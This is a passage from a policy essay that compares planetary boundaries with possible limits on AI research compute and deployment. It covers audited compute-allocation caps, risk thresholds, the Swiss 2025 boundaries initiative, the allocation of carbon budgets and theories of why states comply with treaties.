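2. They convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and use AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs count as capabilities research.
3. They publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they did not count.
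4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company spends 66% of its compute on capabilities if there is no limit and 20% if there is one. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They do not think a year is enough to make such an event safe, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

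The proposal handles algorithmic progress better than a limit on loss does, because it restricts the experiments that lead to new algorithms. But a percentage does not limit the total. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 4.4. If the company doubled its chips every year, that compute would return to its old level in a little over two years, and the company would still be in compliance. Better methods would also let researchers learn more from each chip-hour. A cap on total chip-hours would stop the growth in compute but not the gains from better methods.

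Dean and Larsen expect their basic method to fail against a company determined to get around it. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. How much that error matters depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% might be at 21%, which is 40% over the cap. If it means 6% of the reported share, the true figure would be no higher than about 16%.

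Much of the difficulty is in defining what to count. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and they concede that many cases are borderline. A company might classify a project as safety research when it mostly improves the product. CO2 does not have this problem, because measuring it does not require knowing why someone burned the coal.

Measuring this also requires far more cooperation than measuring CO2. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI requires audited reports of this kind, since a company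 could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

A related proposal measures the limit in months, a unit that doesn't drift. Under a six-month lag, a company could use only models at least six months old for its AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on the research share to be about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The lag is easy to state, but an auditor would still need to check which model each researcher had used.

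### Which of these could measure deployment?

None of these limits restricts deployment scale, and a cap on capabilities research could even increase it. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51% when the company cuts its research. Companies can earn money with the freed chips, which makes the limit more attractive to them while doing little to weaken its protection against self-improving AI. But the added deployment could worsen other harms, such as job losses or loneliness.

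The same audited reports could still provide a measure of deployment. If every large company published its total compute and the share that served customers, anyone could add up the chip-hours used to serve customers. Like the concentration of CO2, that total would combine many sources in one number.

That total would miss models that people run on their own computers. Its meaning would also drift, because a company that halves the compute needed for each answer can give twice as many answers with the same chips. Counting tokens would avoid that drift, but companies split up text differently, so their counts would not be comparable. The hours of human work that AI takes over, the control variable in Kandasamy's welfare model, would keep their meaning however efficient the models become and however companies split up text, but no meter records them. Statisticians would have to estimate them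 from surveys and employment data, and separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes how people work.

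## Could science say where the limit on AI deployment should lie?

Even if statisticians could reliably count the hours of human work that AI takes over, someone would still have to decide how many hours are too many. For CO2, scientists started from a period they knew to be safe, estimated the range of concentrations in which danger begins, and set the boundary at the low end of that range. The same steps do not yet produce a number for AI deployment, mainly because nobody knows how harm grows with use.

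### A baseline of known safety

The closest equivalent of the Holocene is the society of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, which showed that people can live with that amount of AI. Evidence from much earlier, warmer periods helped scientists set the CO2 boundary above the Holocene range. But no past society used more AI than today's, so there is no comparable evidence of how far above the 2022 level it is safe to go.

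The labour market was also changing long before 2022, so a limit meant to keep it as it was that year would not preserve a steady state. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in jobs that did not exist in 1940, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

Regulators could instead use the present as the baseline and ask how much risk each new model adds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, usually prefer this measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but they note that it is unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market. If it does, the baseline rises with every release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk that each seem acceptable can add up to a large total. Climate scientists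 avoid this problem by measuring from 280 ppm every year.

### How does harm grow with use?

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. It covers two, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own informed choices. The report found no effect on overall employment in the evidence available by late 2025, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

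The UN panel's evidence on jobs is mixed. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The comparison is loose, since the American figure covers only young workers. But if the panel is right, the relationship between AI deployment and harm differs from country to country, and new labour laws could change it.

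*The Human Utility Factor* cites one American series that does rise steeply, from 4,247 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2023 to 54,836 in 2025. But the United Nations panel advises caution with such figures because of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what they do with AI. An employer with weak sales may blame AI for job cuts to sound more modern.

For education, politics and mental health, researchers mostly have evidence about individuals. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in maths practice by 48%, and a tutoring system that gave hints improved them by 127%. In a later test of what they had learned, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, and the tutoring system reduced this harm. A measure of deployment scale would count both groups alike because both used AI, but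 the effect on learning depended heavily on the tool's design.

Similarly, the panel cites research in which further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, with no change in the number of people using it. The panel describes the path from individual conversations to effects on whole societies as "poorly understood". Existing studies provide snapshots but do not track the cumulative effect that a harm curve would have to show.

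Economic forecasts are no more settled. Some economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while others expect it to raise GDP by 5–7%. When researchers asked economists, AI researchers and forecasters to predict productivity under several scenarios for AI progress, their answers varied far more within each scenario than between scenarios. The experts mostly disagree about how the economy will respond to AI, so better forecasts of AI progress would settle only a small part of the dispute.

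### Where would the zone of increasing risk begin?

To draw a zone of increasing risk, scientists need some idea of the level of deployment at which risk starts to rise faster. The UN panel's report contains one number that resembles a tipping point. In a scenario that leads to full automation, economic output rises about tenfold, but once AI handles more than about 80% of tasks, real wages fall sharply and workers' share of national income drops from around 60% towards zero. This result comes from an economic model, and nobody has observed such an economy. It suggests that a boundary should lie below 80%, but doesn't show whether 70% or 20% would be safe.

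Kandasamy also argues, in *The Human Utility Factor*, that measures of economic stability hold steady over a wide range of automation levels and then shift abruptly. However, the paper's welfare formula is a smooth curve, so it cannot be used to locate the shift.

A better-documented reason to expect harm to rise faster than use is that a few models now support services in healthcare, finance and education. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that one flaw could cause failures in all of these services at once. But this danger depends on how many customers share a model as well as on the total number of customers, so a country could reduce it by spreading the same amount of use over more suppliers, provided their models did not share the same flaws.

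Delayed effects make the start of the zone even harder to find. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly raised their productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors. The UN panel thinks AI may follow a similar path, so weak effects today do not rule out large ones later. Harm could be delayed in the same way, and a society could enter the zone years before its employment statistics show anything unusual. The climate also responds slowly to CO2, but physicists can estimate how much warming a given concentration will eventually cause.

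### Starting from the tolerable risk

Regulators of aviation and nuclear power first decide how much risk is tolerable, then derive safety requirements from that. In Britain, a nuclear plant poses an unacceptable risk if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying because of it. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

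Koessler and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose a similar method for advanced AI models:

1. A regulator or company states the tolerable risk as a likelihood and a severity, such as a given chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the steps from something an AI system can do to the harm that might follow.
3. They estimate how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the tolerable level, unless the developer adds safeguards.
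4. The developer tests its models against that capability threshold.

This method makes the value judgement explicit and makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an inconvenient estimate, that the risk was acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues would therefore let risk thresholds inform decisions and use capability tests as the main trigger.

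Researchers have since tried to improve the estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks. They asked experts how AI would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do, then combined the answers in a simulation. Their models relate harm to AI's scores on hacking tests, but a harm curve for deployment would have to relate harm to the amount of use. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that AI companies' own policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds common in aviation and nuclear power, and that outsiders have no established way to validate the risk a developer accepts before a release.

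Even good estimates would not automatically limit the scale of deployment, just as the thresholds in aviation and nuclear power do not. Under American rules, failures that prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. That would permit an average of one such failure every ten years if airlines flew 100 million hours a year, and one every five years if they flew twice as much, even though every plane would still comply. To limit the total risk, a regulator would have to set a tolerable level for society as a whole and add up every company's contribution. Ten companies that each accept a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster together create a chance of about one in 100,000.

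Koessler and colleagues also suggest that a threshold could cover only direct harms, to keep the analysis manageable. They give harm to workers displaced by AI as an example of what could be left out, but that harm is one of the main reasons for wanting to limit the scale of deployment.

### From tolerated harm to permitted use

If each use of AI does the same average amount of harm, the limit follows from a simple division:

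permitted scale = tolerated harm ÷ harm per unit of use

Suppose a society tolerates 10,000 serious injuries a year from chatbots, including those from suicide attempts and dangerous medical advice. Suppose experts' estimates of the yearly risk to each user range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. These numbers are invented, because no study gives such a range for all chatbot use.

| Serious injuries per user per year | Permitted number of users |
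|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and so do the limits based on them. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Under the most pessimistic estimate, over nine in ten of them would have to stop, while under the two most optimistic, everyone on Earth could use a chatbot without reaching the limit.

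The zone of uncertainty for CO2 runs from 350 to 450 ppm, a factor of about 1.3. A fairer measure counts only the CO2 added since pre-industrial times, which gives a range of 70 to 170 ppm, a factor of 2.4. That range is narrow enough that scientists could place the boundary at the cautious end without making it absurdly strict. With a thousandfold range, the same caution would lead to a limit that hardly any government would adopt.

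The division is also valid only if doubling use doubles harm. If harm grew with the square of use, the same uncertainty about the size of the harm would make the permitted scale of use uncertain by a factor of only about 32. Knowing how harm grows with use would therefore help a great deal in setting a limit, even if the size of the harm remained uncertain.

How much harm to tolerate is also open to dispute. Koessler and colleagues report that the yearly probability regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The British figure for transporting dangerous substances is at the lax end, and a Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels is at the strict end. Better accident data would not remove this 100,000-fold difference, because it concerns how much risk people will accept.

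Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators went further and used aviation to work out how much benefit justifies a given risk of death, measuring benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, since a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than it earns for the company whose model helped to make it.

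### Act now, wait or adapt?

Some people would set a rough limit now because the evidence may come too late. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait" when the UN panel published its report (UN News, 2026), but he was calling for shared rules in general and did not propose a cap. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas electricity took decades to reach most households. Some of the damage may also last. Kandasamy cites research in which displaced middle-skill workers had still not regained their former earnings ten years later.

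Opponents can reply that a limit without a harm curve is arbitrary and deprives people of real benefits. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and thousands of patients at risk have kept their sight because clinics were ready to treat them. A cap on total AI use would restrict this screening as well as apps that flatter lonely teenagers. The *International AI Safety Report* presents the choice as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting may leave people unprotected.

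Precaution makes a better case for slowing the growth of deployment than for setting a fixed maximum. To choose a rate of growth, a government mainly needs to know how long harm takes to appear in its data, not where the danger begins. But if the effects of AI take decades to appear, as those of electricity did, a tolerable rate of growth would give little protection.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economic effects of AI will be gradual because organisations change slowly, however fast the models improve. The speed of ChatGPT sign-ups is weak evidence against this claim, since opening an account is much easier than reorganising a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor favour building resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over restricting who may have AI, because they think restrictions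 concentrate the technology in a few hands and make society more fragile.

Resilience has weaknesses of its own. The *International AI Safety Report* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Everyone benefits a little from them, so no single company or ministry has much reason to fund them. They can also fail where one system depends on another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

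For job losses, resilience is still the more promising approach, because governments already know how to run unemployment insurance and retraining. It is much less convincing for a disaster nobody could recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a limit to their argument in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project. The two groups agree that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, but also that AI would stop being a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed a strong form of AGI.

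Greater resilience can also allow a higher limit. If better crisis services halved serious injuries per chatbot user, the permitted number of users in the example would double. A government could therefore set a strict limit and relax it as measured harm fell, which would give companies a commercial reason to make their products safer.

### Doesn't society adapt to the climate too?

People adapt to warming with sea walls, irrigation and air conditioning, so the harm from each added ppm of CO2 is not fixed either. A heatwave that would kill thousands in a poor country can kill far fewer in a rich one. If adaptation ruled out scientific limits, it would seem to rule out the CO2 boundary too.

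The CO2 boundary survives the objection because it concerns an earlier step. CO2 traps heat, the heat melts ice, and the meltwater raises the sea, which floods a city. A sea wall can protect the city, but it can't stop Greenland's ice from melting. Scientists set the boundary to protect the ice sheets and the rest of the Earth system, so they did not have to predict how well people would cope.

AI deployment has no such link that they could use instead. The limit should protect society, but society also adapts. It changes when workers retrain or voters learn to distrust fake videos, which is why the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's Silicon Boundaries can move.

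Climate limits move in the same way when they directly concern people. The "just" limit of 1°C that Rockström, Gupta and colleagues proposed rests partly on how many people would face dangerous heat. Better housing and cheap cooling could make 1°C less harmful, although somebody would have to pay for them. A limit on AI deployment is more like this just limit than like the 350 ppm boundary.

### Who would choose the number?

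Researchers could inform the choice of a limit by estimating how much of a particular harm to expect at different levels of AI use, with and without certain safeguards, and by stating how uncertain each estimate is. A political body could then choose a level and defend its choice in public.

AI companies now decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to make that decision, and point to the public consultation that American nuclear regulators held on their safety goals. The UN panel could supply estimates, but its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it would not choose the limit itself. Its mandate also excludes military uses.

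Which body should set a limit depends on the harm. If Danish institutions protect workers better than American ones, Denmark's parliament could reasonably permit more automation than the US Congress, and a single global figure would suit neither country. Cyberattacks, however, cross borders, so one country's lax limit would endanger the others, and governments would have to set that limit together. That would be hard to do fairly, because 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

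Any of these bodies would need much better data. AI companies report their own user numbers, but none publishes a total that can be compared across platforms. The UN panel wants statistics offices to update their methods and obtain more data from developers while protecting users' privacy. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026).

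Lawmakers could start with narrow harms, for which some measurements already exist. The panel cites studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions when people used chatbots for mental health. A legislature could cap that rate, and independent testers could check each new version against the cap before its release. Like the aviation rule, this would make each use safer without limiting the number of uses.

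## Have planetary boundaries changed what governments do?

Planetary boundaries now appear in government strategies and official statistics, but no treaty makes the nine limits binding. In 2012, negotiators removed a reference to the boundaries from a draft of the final document for the UN's Rio+20 conference on sustainable development, partly because some poorer countries feared it would push their economic development down the agenda.

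### From a scientific paper to official goals

The European Parliament and Council put the planetary boundaries into a legal act, the *General Union Environment Action Programme to 2030* (2022). It sets the goal that by 2050 at the latest people "live well, within the planetary boundaries". It also calls for the EU to bring its consumption footprint within them "as soon as possible". This footprint is the environmental damage from everything people in the EU consume, including imported goods. But the programme gives no values for the boundaries and does not set Europe's share of the global limits. It calls for penalties strong enough to deter breaches of other EU environmental laws, but sets none for missing the 2050 goal.

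The programme does require yearly monitoring, and the results are poor. The footprint was about 5% larger in 2023 than in 2010, and the European Environment Agency expects it to keep growing (*Monitoring report on the progress towards the 8th EAP objectives 2025*, 2025). The agency says the EU probably exceeds its fair share of the boundaries in five categories, including climate change. Of the 28 indicators the agency tracks, none had a better outlook than the year before and three had a worse one.

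The EU's greenhouse gas emissions, however, are falling, and a separate law commits the EU to climate neutrality by 2050. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them is not enough to credit the binding law or blame the vague goal. The emissions target covers gases released inside the EU. If a factory moves to Asia and Europeans keep buying its products, emissions in the EU fall but the footprint does not.

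Several countries have used the framework to assess themselves. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister, 2021), a study for the Swiss environment office, lists the early examples. Sweden's environmental protection agency commissioned the first national study, published in 2013. Germany made living within the boundaries a priority of its 2016 environmental programme, and the Dutch environmental assessment agency published a study in 2018. Switzerland regularly compares its footprint with the boundaries, and the city of Zurich has also done so.

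Swissinfo's *Swiss ‘environmental responsibility’ initiative* reports that Germany's 2021 sustainability strategy says the boundaries must form the basis of all political decisions. This commitment is sweeping, but it is not a cap, and ministers can still decide how quickly to act on it.

Companies have a voluntary equivalent called science-based targets. Thousands have set greenhouse gas emissions targets through the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks them against the Paris Agreement's temperature goals rather than the 350 ppm boundary. Targets for water and land are closer to the planetary boundaries framework but much rarer. The first three companies to adopt independently checked water or land targets, in October 2024, were the drug maker GSK, the cement maker Holcim and the luxury goods group Kering.

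### The Swiss vote of February 2025

Swiss voters had the chance to write the boundaries into their constitution. The youth wing of the Green Party launched a popular initiative in 2021 that gathered 105,940 valid signatures, according to the Federal Council, the country's government.

Under the proposed article, economic activities could use resources and release pollutants only to the extent that the natural foundations of life could bear. Within ten years, the environmental damage from Swiss consumption would have had to fall within the planetary boundaries, scaled to Switzerland's share of the world's population. The text listed climate change, biodiversity loss, water use, land use, and nitrogen and phosphorus. The authorities would have chosen the measures, which had to be socially acceptable in Switzerland and abroad.

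The Swiss Federal Council's *Erläuterungen des Bundesrates* (2025), the official booklet sent to voters, estimates the cuts needed per person from 2018 levels. Greenhouse gas emissions would have had to fall by over 90%, the impact on biodiversity by about three quarters, and nitrogen pollution by about half.

In the same booklet, the campaigners pointed to about 500 heat-related deaths in Switzerland in 2023 and to deadly storms the following summer. They argued that the economy uses far more than nature can replace, and that changing this would create lasting jobs. They also said that very rich people and large companies would carry more of the burden, and that poorer households would pay nothing extra. Swissinfo reports that 83 Swiss scientists supported the proposal.

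The Swiss government agreed that the country exceeds its share of the boundaries for climate, biodiversity and nitrogen, but rejected the remedy. It warned that rules and bans would affect how people live, eat and travel, and that higher prices would hurt people on low incomes most. It said companies might leave and strict product rules could conflict with trade agreements. It considered ten years too short to work out solutions that could win a majority, and argued that drastic cuts by Switzerland alone would hardly affect the global environment.

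The business federation economiesuisse said that only 15 countries had a small enough footprint to meet the initiative's requirements, and that most of them were unstable, such as Afghanistan, Haiti and Madagascar. This is a fair warning that no rich country has shown how to meet those requirements, but it is not evidence that a small footprint makes a country poor, since Haiti's poverty has many other causes.

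Both chambers of the Swiss parliament had opposed the initiative, by 133 to 61 and 31 to 11. On 9 February 2025, 69.84% of voters rejected it, according to Le News (2025). The closest cantonal result was in Basel-City, where 54.66% voted no, though the initiative won majorities in a few towns, including Lausanne and Biel. Turnout was about 38%, below the average of 45%, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss voters reject green overhaul of economy*.

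The result of the 2025 vote is stronger evidence of how voters viewed the initiative's speed and cost than of whether they trusted the science. In June 2023, 59% of Swiss voters had approved a law that commits the country to net zero emissions by 2050. That law allowed 27 years instead of the initiative's ten, offered subsidies for new heating systems, and left out most of the pollution from making imported goods, which the initiative would have counted. Politicians on both sides of the 2025 vote agreed that voters still cared about the environment but disliked the initiative's way of protecting it.

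### How to share out a global limit

Swiss consumption causes about a quarter of one per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so the government was right that Swiss cuts alone would barely matter. But many other countries could say the same, and together they emit a great deal, so a global limit doesn't restrain any of them until someone divides it into national shares.

The initiative would have divided it by population. Kulionis and colleagues compare this with two other rules, using Swiss consumption in 2016. They first work out how much the world could emit each year:

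1. They start with a global budget of 395 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards, which gives a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.
2. They add the 168 billion tonnes emitted in the previous four years, for a total of 563 billion.
3. They divide by the 84 years to 2100, which gives 6.7 billion tonnes a year.
4. They multiply by 1.25 to allow for other greenhouse gases, which gives about 8.4 billion tonnes a year of CO2 equivalent.

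Each rule then gives Switzerland a fraction of this amount:

equal shares = Swiss population ÷ world population

present use = Swiss emissions ÷ world emissions

ability to pay = Swiss workers × (output per worker)^(−0.5) ÷ the same quantity summed over all countries

Under the ability-to-pay rule, a country with four times another's output per worker gets half the budget per worker. The reasoning is that richer countries can better afford to cut their emissions.

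| Rule | Swiss budget per person per year | Cut needed from 13.0 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Present use | 2.4 tonnes | 82% |
| Equal shares | About 1.1 tonnes | 91% |
| Ability to pay | 0.3 tonnes | 98% |

The most generous rule gives Switzerland a share eight times as large as the strictest rule does. Aiming for 2°C instead of 1.5°C, with the same 50% chance of meeting the goal, would make every share only 2.6 times as large, so the choice of rule matters more to Switzerland than the choice between the two temperature goals.

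Climate science cannot determine which principle is right. Sharing by present use rewards countries that already pollute heavily and leaves poor ones little room to expand their energy supply. Equal shares would require very steep cuts from rich countries. Kulionis and colleagues leave out past emissions, largely because of gaps in the data, and counting those emissions would probably shrink the Swiss share further. They do not say which principle is fairest. They average the three results to get 1.3 tonnes, but giving each principle equal weight is also a value judgement.

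Even so, disagreement about fairness is a weak excuse for doing nothing about the climate, because all three rules require Switzerland to cut its emissions by more than four fifths. For fresh water, whether Switzerland is over its limit depends on the rule. Its consumption uses 244 cubic metres per person a year, which is less than half of an equal share (about 534) but well over the 150 it would get under ability to pay.

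Someone also has to decide whose emissions to count. The figure of 13.0 tonnes includes the emissions from making imported goods and leaves out those from making exports. If Switzerland instead counted what its own companies and households emit, the figure would fall by about half, to 6.4 tonnes.

Dividing a limit among companies is harder still, since a company has no population to base an equal share on. One method first gives each country a budget by population, then divides it among industries by the economic value they add. This favours banks and drug makers, which add a lot of value. Dividing the budget by ability to pay gives the same industries very little. A company that can choose its own method can therefore make its target much easier to meet.

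### Planetary commons

Some of the systems that keep the Earth stable lie within individual countries. *The planetary commons* (Rockström, Kotzé and colleagues, 2024) proposes a new legal category for them. International law already treats the high seas and deep seabed, outer space, Antarctica and, less clearly, the atmosphere as global commons, which are areas beyond national borders shared by all states. The planetary commons would add tropical rainforests, permafrost, coral reefs and other systems that regulate the Earth, wherever they are.

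States would have a duty to look after these systems for everyone. A country with a large rainforest could no longer treat clearing it as purely its own business, but other countries would owe it support and compensation. Rockström and colleagues want several levels of governance that work together, rather than a single world authority. They draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources.

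The proposal addresses a real gap, because a country can currently destroy a forest that stabilises the climate for everyone while staying within its legal rights. But it would require states to accept limits on their sovereignty, and Rockström and colleagues do not design the institutions in detail. Compensation would raise the allocation problem again, because somebody would have to decide how much a standing forest is worth to the rest of the world and which countries should pay.

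### Rule by experts

Critics of the boundaries worry that a small group of scientists could make political decisions for everyone else. This is a bigger concern for the planetary commons proposal than for a scientific diagram, because the proposal would create duties for states. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a post in Latin America or Asia, and only one lists a post in Africa, though these three regions contain most of the world's tropical rainforest.

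Two of the 22 are Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim, who argued in 2020 that deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice. Their names on the paper suggest that someone can object to scientists choosing the limits and still want stronger global rules. The paper calls for just and inclusive governance but leaves open who would have the final say.

The Swiss initiative shows how the problem could arise. It referred to "the planetary boundaries" without giving values, so later scientific revisions might have changed what the constitution required. It also listed water use as an area to limit, but scientists dropped that measure seven months after the campaigners submitted their signatures. Swiss lawmakers would have had to decide whether to follow the new science or the constitution's wording.

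The criticism that planetary boundaries would let experts rule is mainly a warning about what could happen if the boundaries gained legal force. So far, they have not given experts that power. In Switzerland, parliament debated the limits, voters rejected them, and the government kept its existing policy.

### Have the boundaries restrained anyone?

Rockström and colleagues found three boundaries crossed in 2009, and later assessments found four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025. The increase seems to show that publishing a limit does little to make people keep to it, but it exaggerates the decline because scientists also changed what they assessed and how. The 2009 paper assessed only seven of the framework's nine processes. Scientists counted the boundary for novel entities as crossed in 2023, after assessing it for the first time, and the one for freshwater after changing the variable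 they used to measure it.

The concentration of CO2 is better evidence because its boundary and method of measurement have not changed. It rose by about 1.7 ppm a year between 1987 and 2009, and by about 2.3 ppm a year since then. The 2009 papers did not stop the rise, but it might have been even faster without them, and governments had never agreed to treat 350 ppm as a limit.

Defenders of the framework can reply that it works indirectly, by shaping what governments aim for and what courts expect of them. The courts have produced the most concrete results, though mostly with carbon budgets based on the Paris Agreement. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court found that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court drew on a national carbon budget that government advisers had calculated as Germany's share, by population, of a global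 budget. Parliament then moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, partly because the country had not set a national limit on emissions through a carbon budget or a similar method.

These rulings show that a scientific limit can gain legal force once someone has worked out a country's share of it. They are weaker evidence that the planetary boundaries themselves can do so, because both cases concerned the climate, for which governments already had a treaty and their own scientific panel.

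Nitrogen would make a better test, because no global treaty caps its use. Researchers could compare countries that calculated their share of the nitrogen boundary early, such as Sweden and Switzerland, with similar countries that did not. If the framework has had an effect, nitrogen pollution should have started to fall faster in the first group after those studies came out. Researchers would have to compare changes in each country's trend rather than pollution levels, since governments that commission such studies may already care more about the environment. They would also need data collected consistently. Richardson and colleagues put the world's nitrogen use at 190 million tonnes a year in 2023, while more recent assessments put it at about 165 million, and so large a drop in so short a time probably reflects a change of method.

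Government records could provide more direct evidence of whether the framework changed policy. Drafts of a fertiliser law, for example, might show that officials tightened a limit after seeing a study of their country's share of a planetary boundary. Or they might show that officials had already chosen the limit and added a reference to planetary boundaries afterwards, in which case the framework would have changed only the law's wording.

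## Why would anyone keep to a limit that carries no penalty?

States keep many treaties that nobody could punish them for breaking, and scholars disagree about why. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments generally try to do what they have promised. If so, a limit on AI could hold without sanctions as long as it was clear and the parties were able to meet it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) replies that governments mostly promise what they would have done anyway, in which case the limit would hold only while it required very little of them.

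### Two explanations for a good record

A government can't constantly reconsider every treaty, so its officials follow the existing rule unless someone makes a strong case against it. The treaty probably also suits the government, since nobody forced it to sign and it may have spent years negotiating the terms. Chayes and Chayes add that officials, like most people, feel some obligation to obey the law.

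When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes mostly blame vague treaty wording, a lack of means, or the time that change takes. Any government can stop its own nuclear tests, but to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% it has to change what power companies and drivers do. That takes laws, inspectors and money, which punishment doesn't provide. Economic and military sanctions are also costly and hard to organise, so states seldom use them.

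Chayes and Chayes say they are assuming that states tend to comply, because they see no way to test it. For instance, it is unclear how a researcher should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also note that compliance doesn't guarantee success. Whaling nations kept to their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

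Downs and colleagues accept that states comply well with treaties, but they offer a different explanation, which is that states can choose treaties that are easy to keep. The SALT II arms agreement, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. They compare this to a school board member who finds that the local orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

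Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and so need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The retaliation need not come from a central authority, and Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective kind may be decentralised, with other members acting on their own.

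The two sides agree on most of the record but differ over what would happen if treaties required more. For a cap on AI, the warning from Downs and colleagues seems more important. Perfect compliance with the reporting duties in California's SB 53, for instance, would be weak evidence that the same companies would obey a rule against training their next model. Chayes and Chayes are more helpful on the details, since an honest company could break a cap on capabilities research by misclassifying a borderline project.

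### When the danger is the penalty

Even a demanding limit can hold without sanctions if crossing it is bad enough for whoever crosses it. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) shows that this can happen when countries know exactly where a catastrophe begins, in which case "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

In a small example, ten players can each give up to 10 units, and they lose 1 for each unit they give. If the total falls short of a threshold, every player loses 30. A unit might represent a cut in emissions or, in AI, computing power that a company leaves unused.

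Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 50. If each player gives 5, nobody gains by cheating, because a player who gives nothing saves 5 but loses 30. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing course alone.

Everyone giving nothing is also stable. If nine players give nothing, the tenth can add at most 10 units, which is far short of 50 and is wasted. The players have to move from the bad outcome to the good one together, and a treaty is very useful for this. It needs no threats, because each player only has to be convinced that the others will give their 5.

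Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each unit given raises the chance of safety by one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 to the giver (1% of 30) but costs 1, so a selfish player gives nothing. The same unit is worth 3 to the ten players together, so they would do best to give all 100 units, which would remove the danger at a cost of 10 each. If they all act selfishly, each loses 30.

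This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. A treaty cannot solve it just by making clear what the players can expect of one another.

Between these two cases there is a dividing line, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, work out for a similar game. In the example, it comes to:

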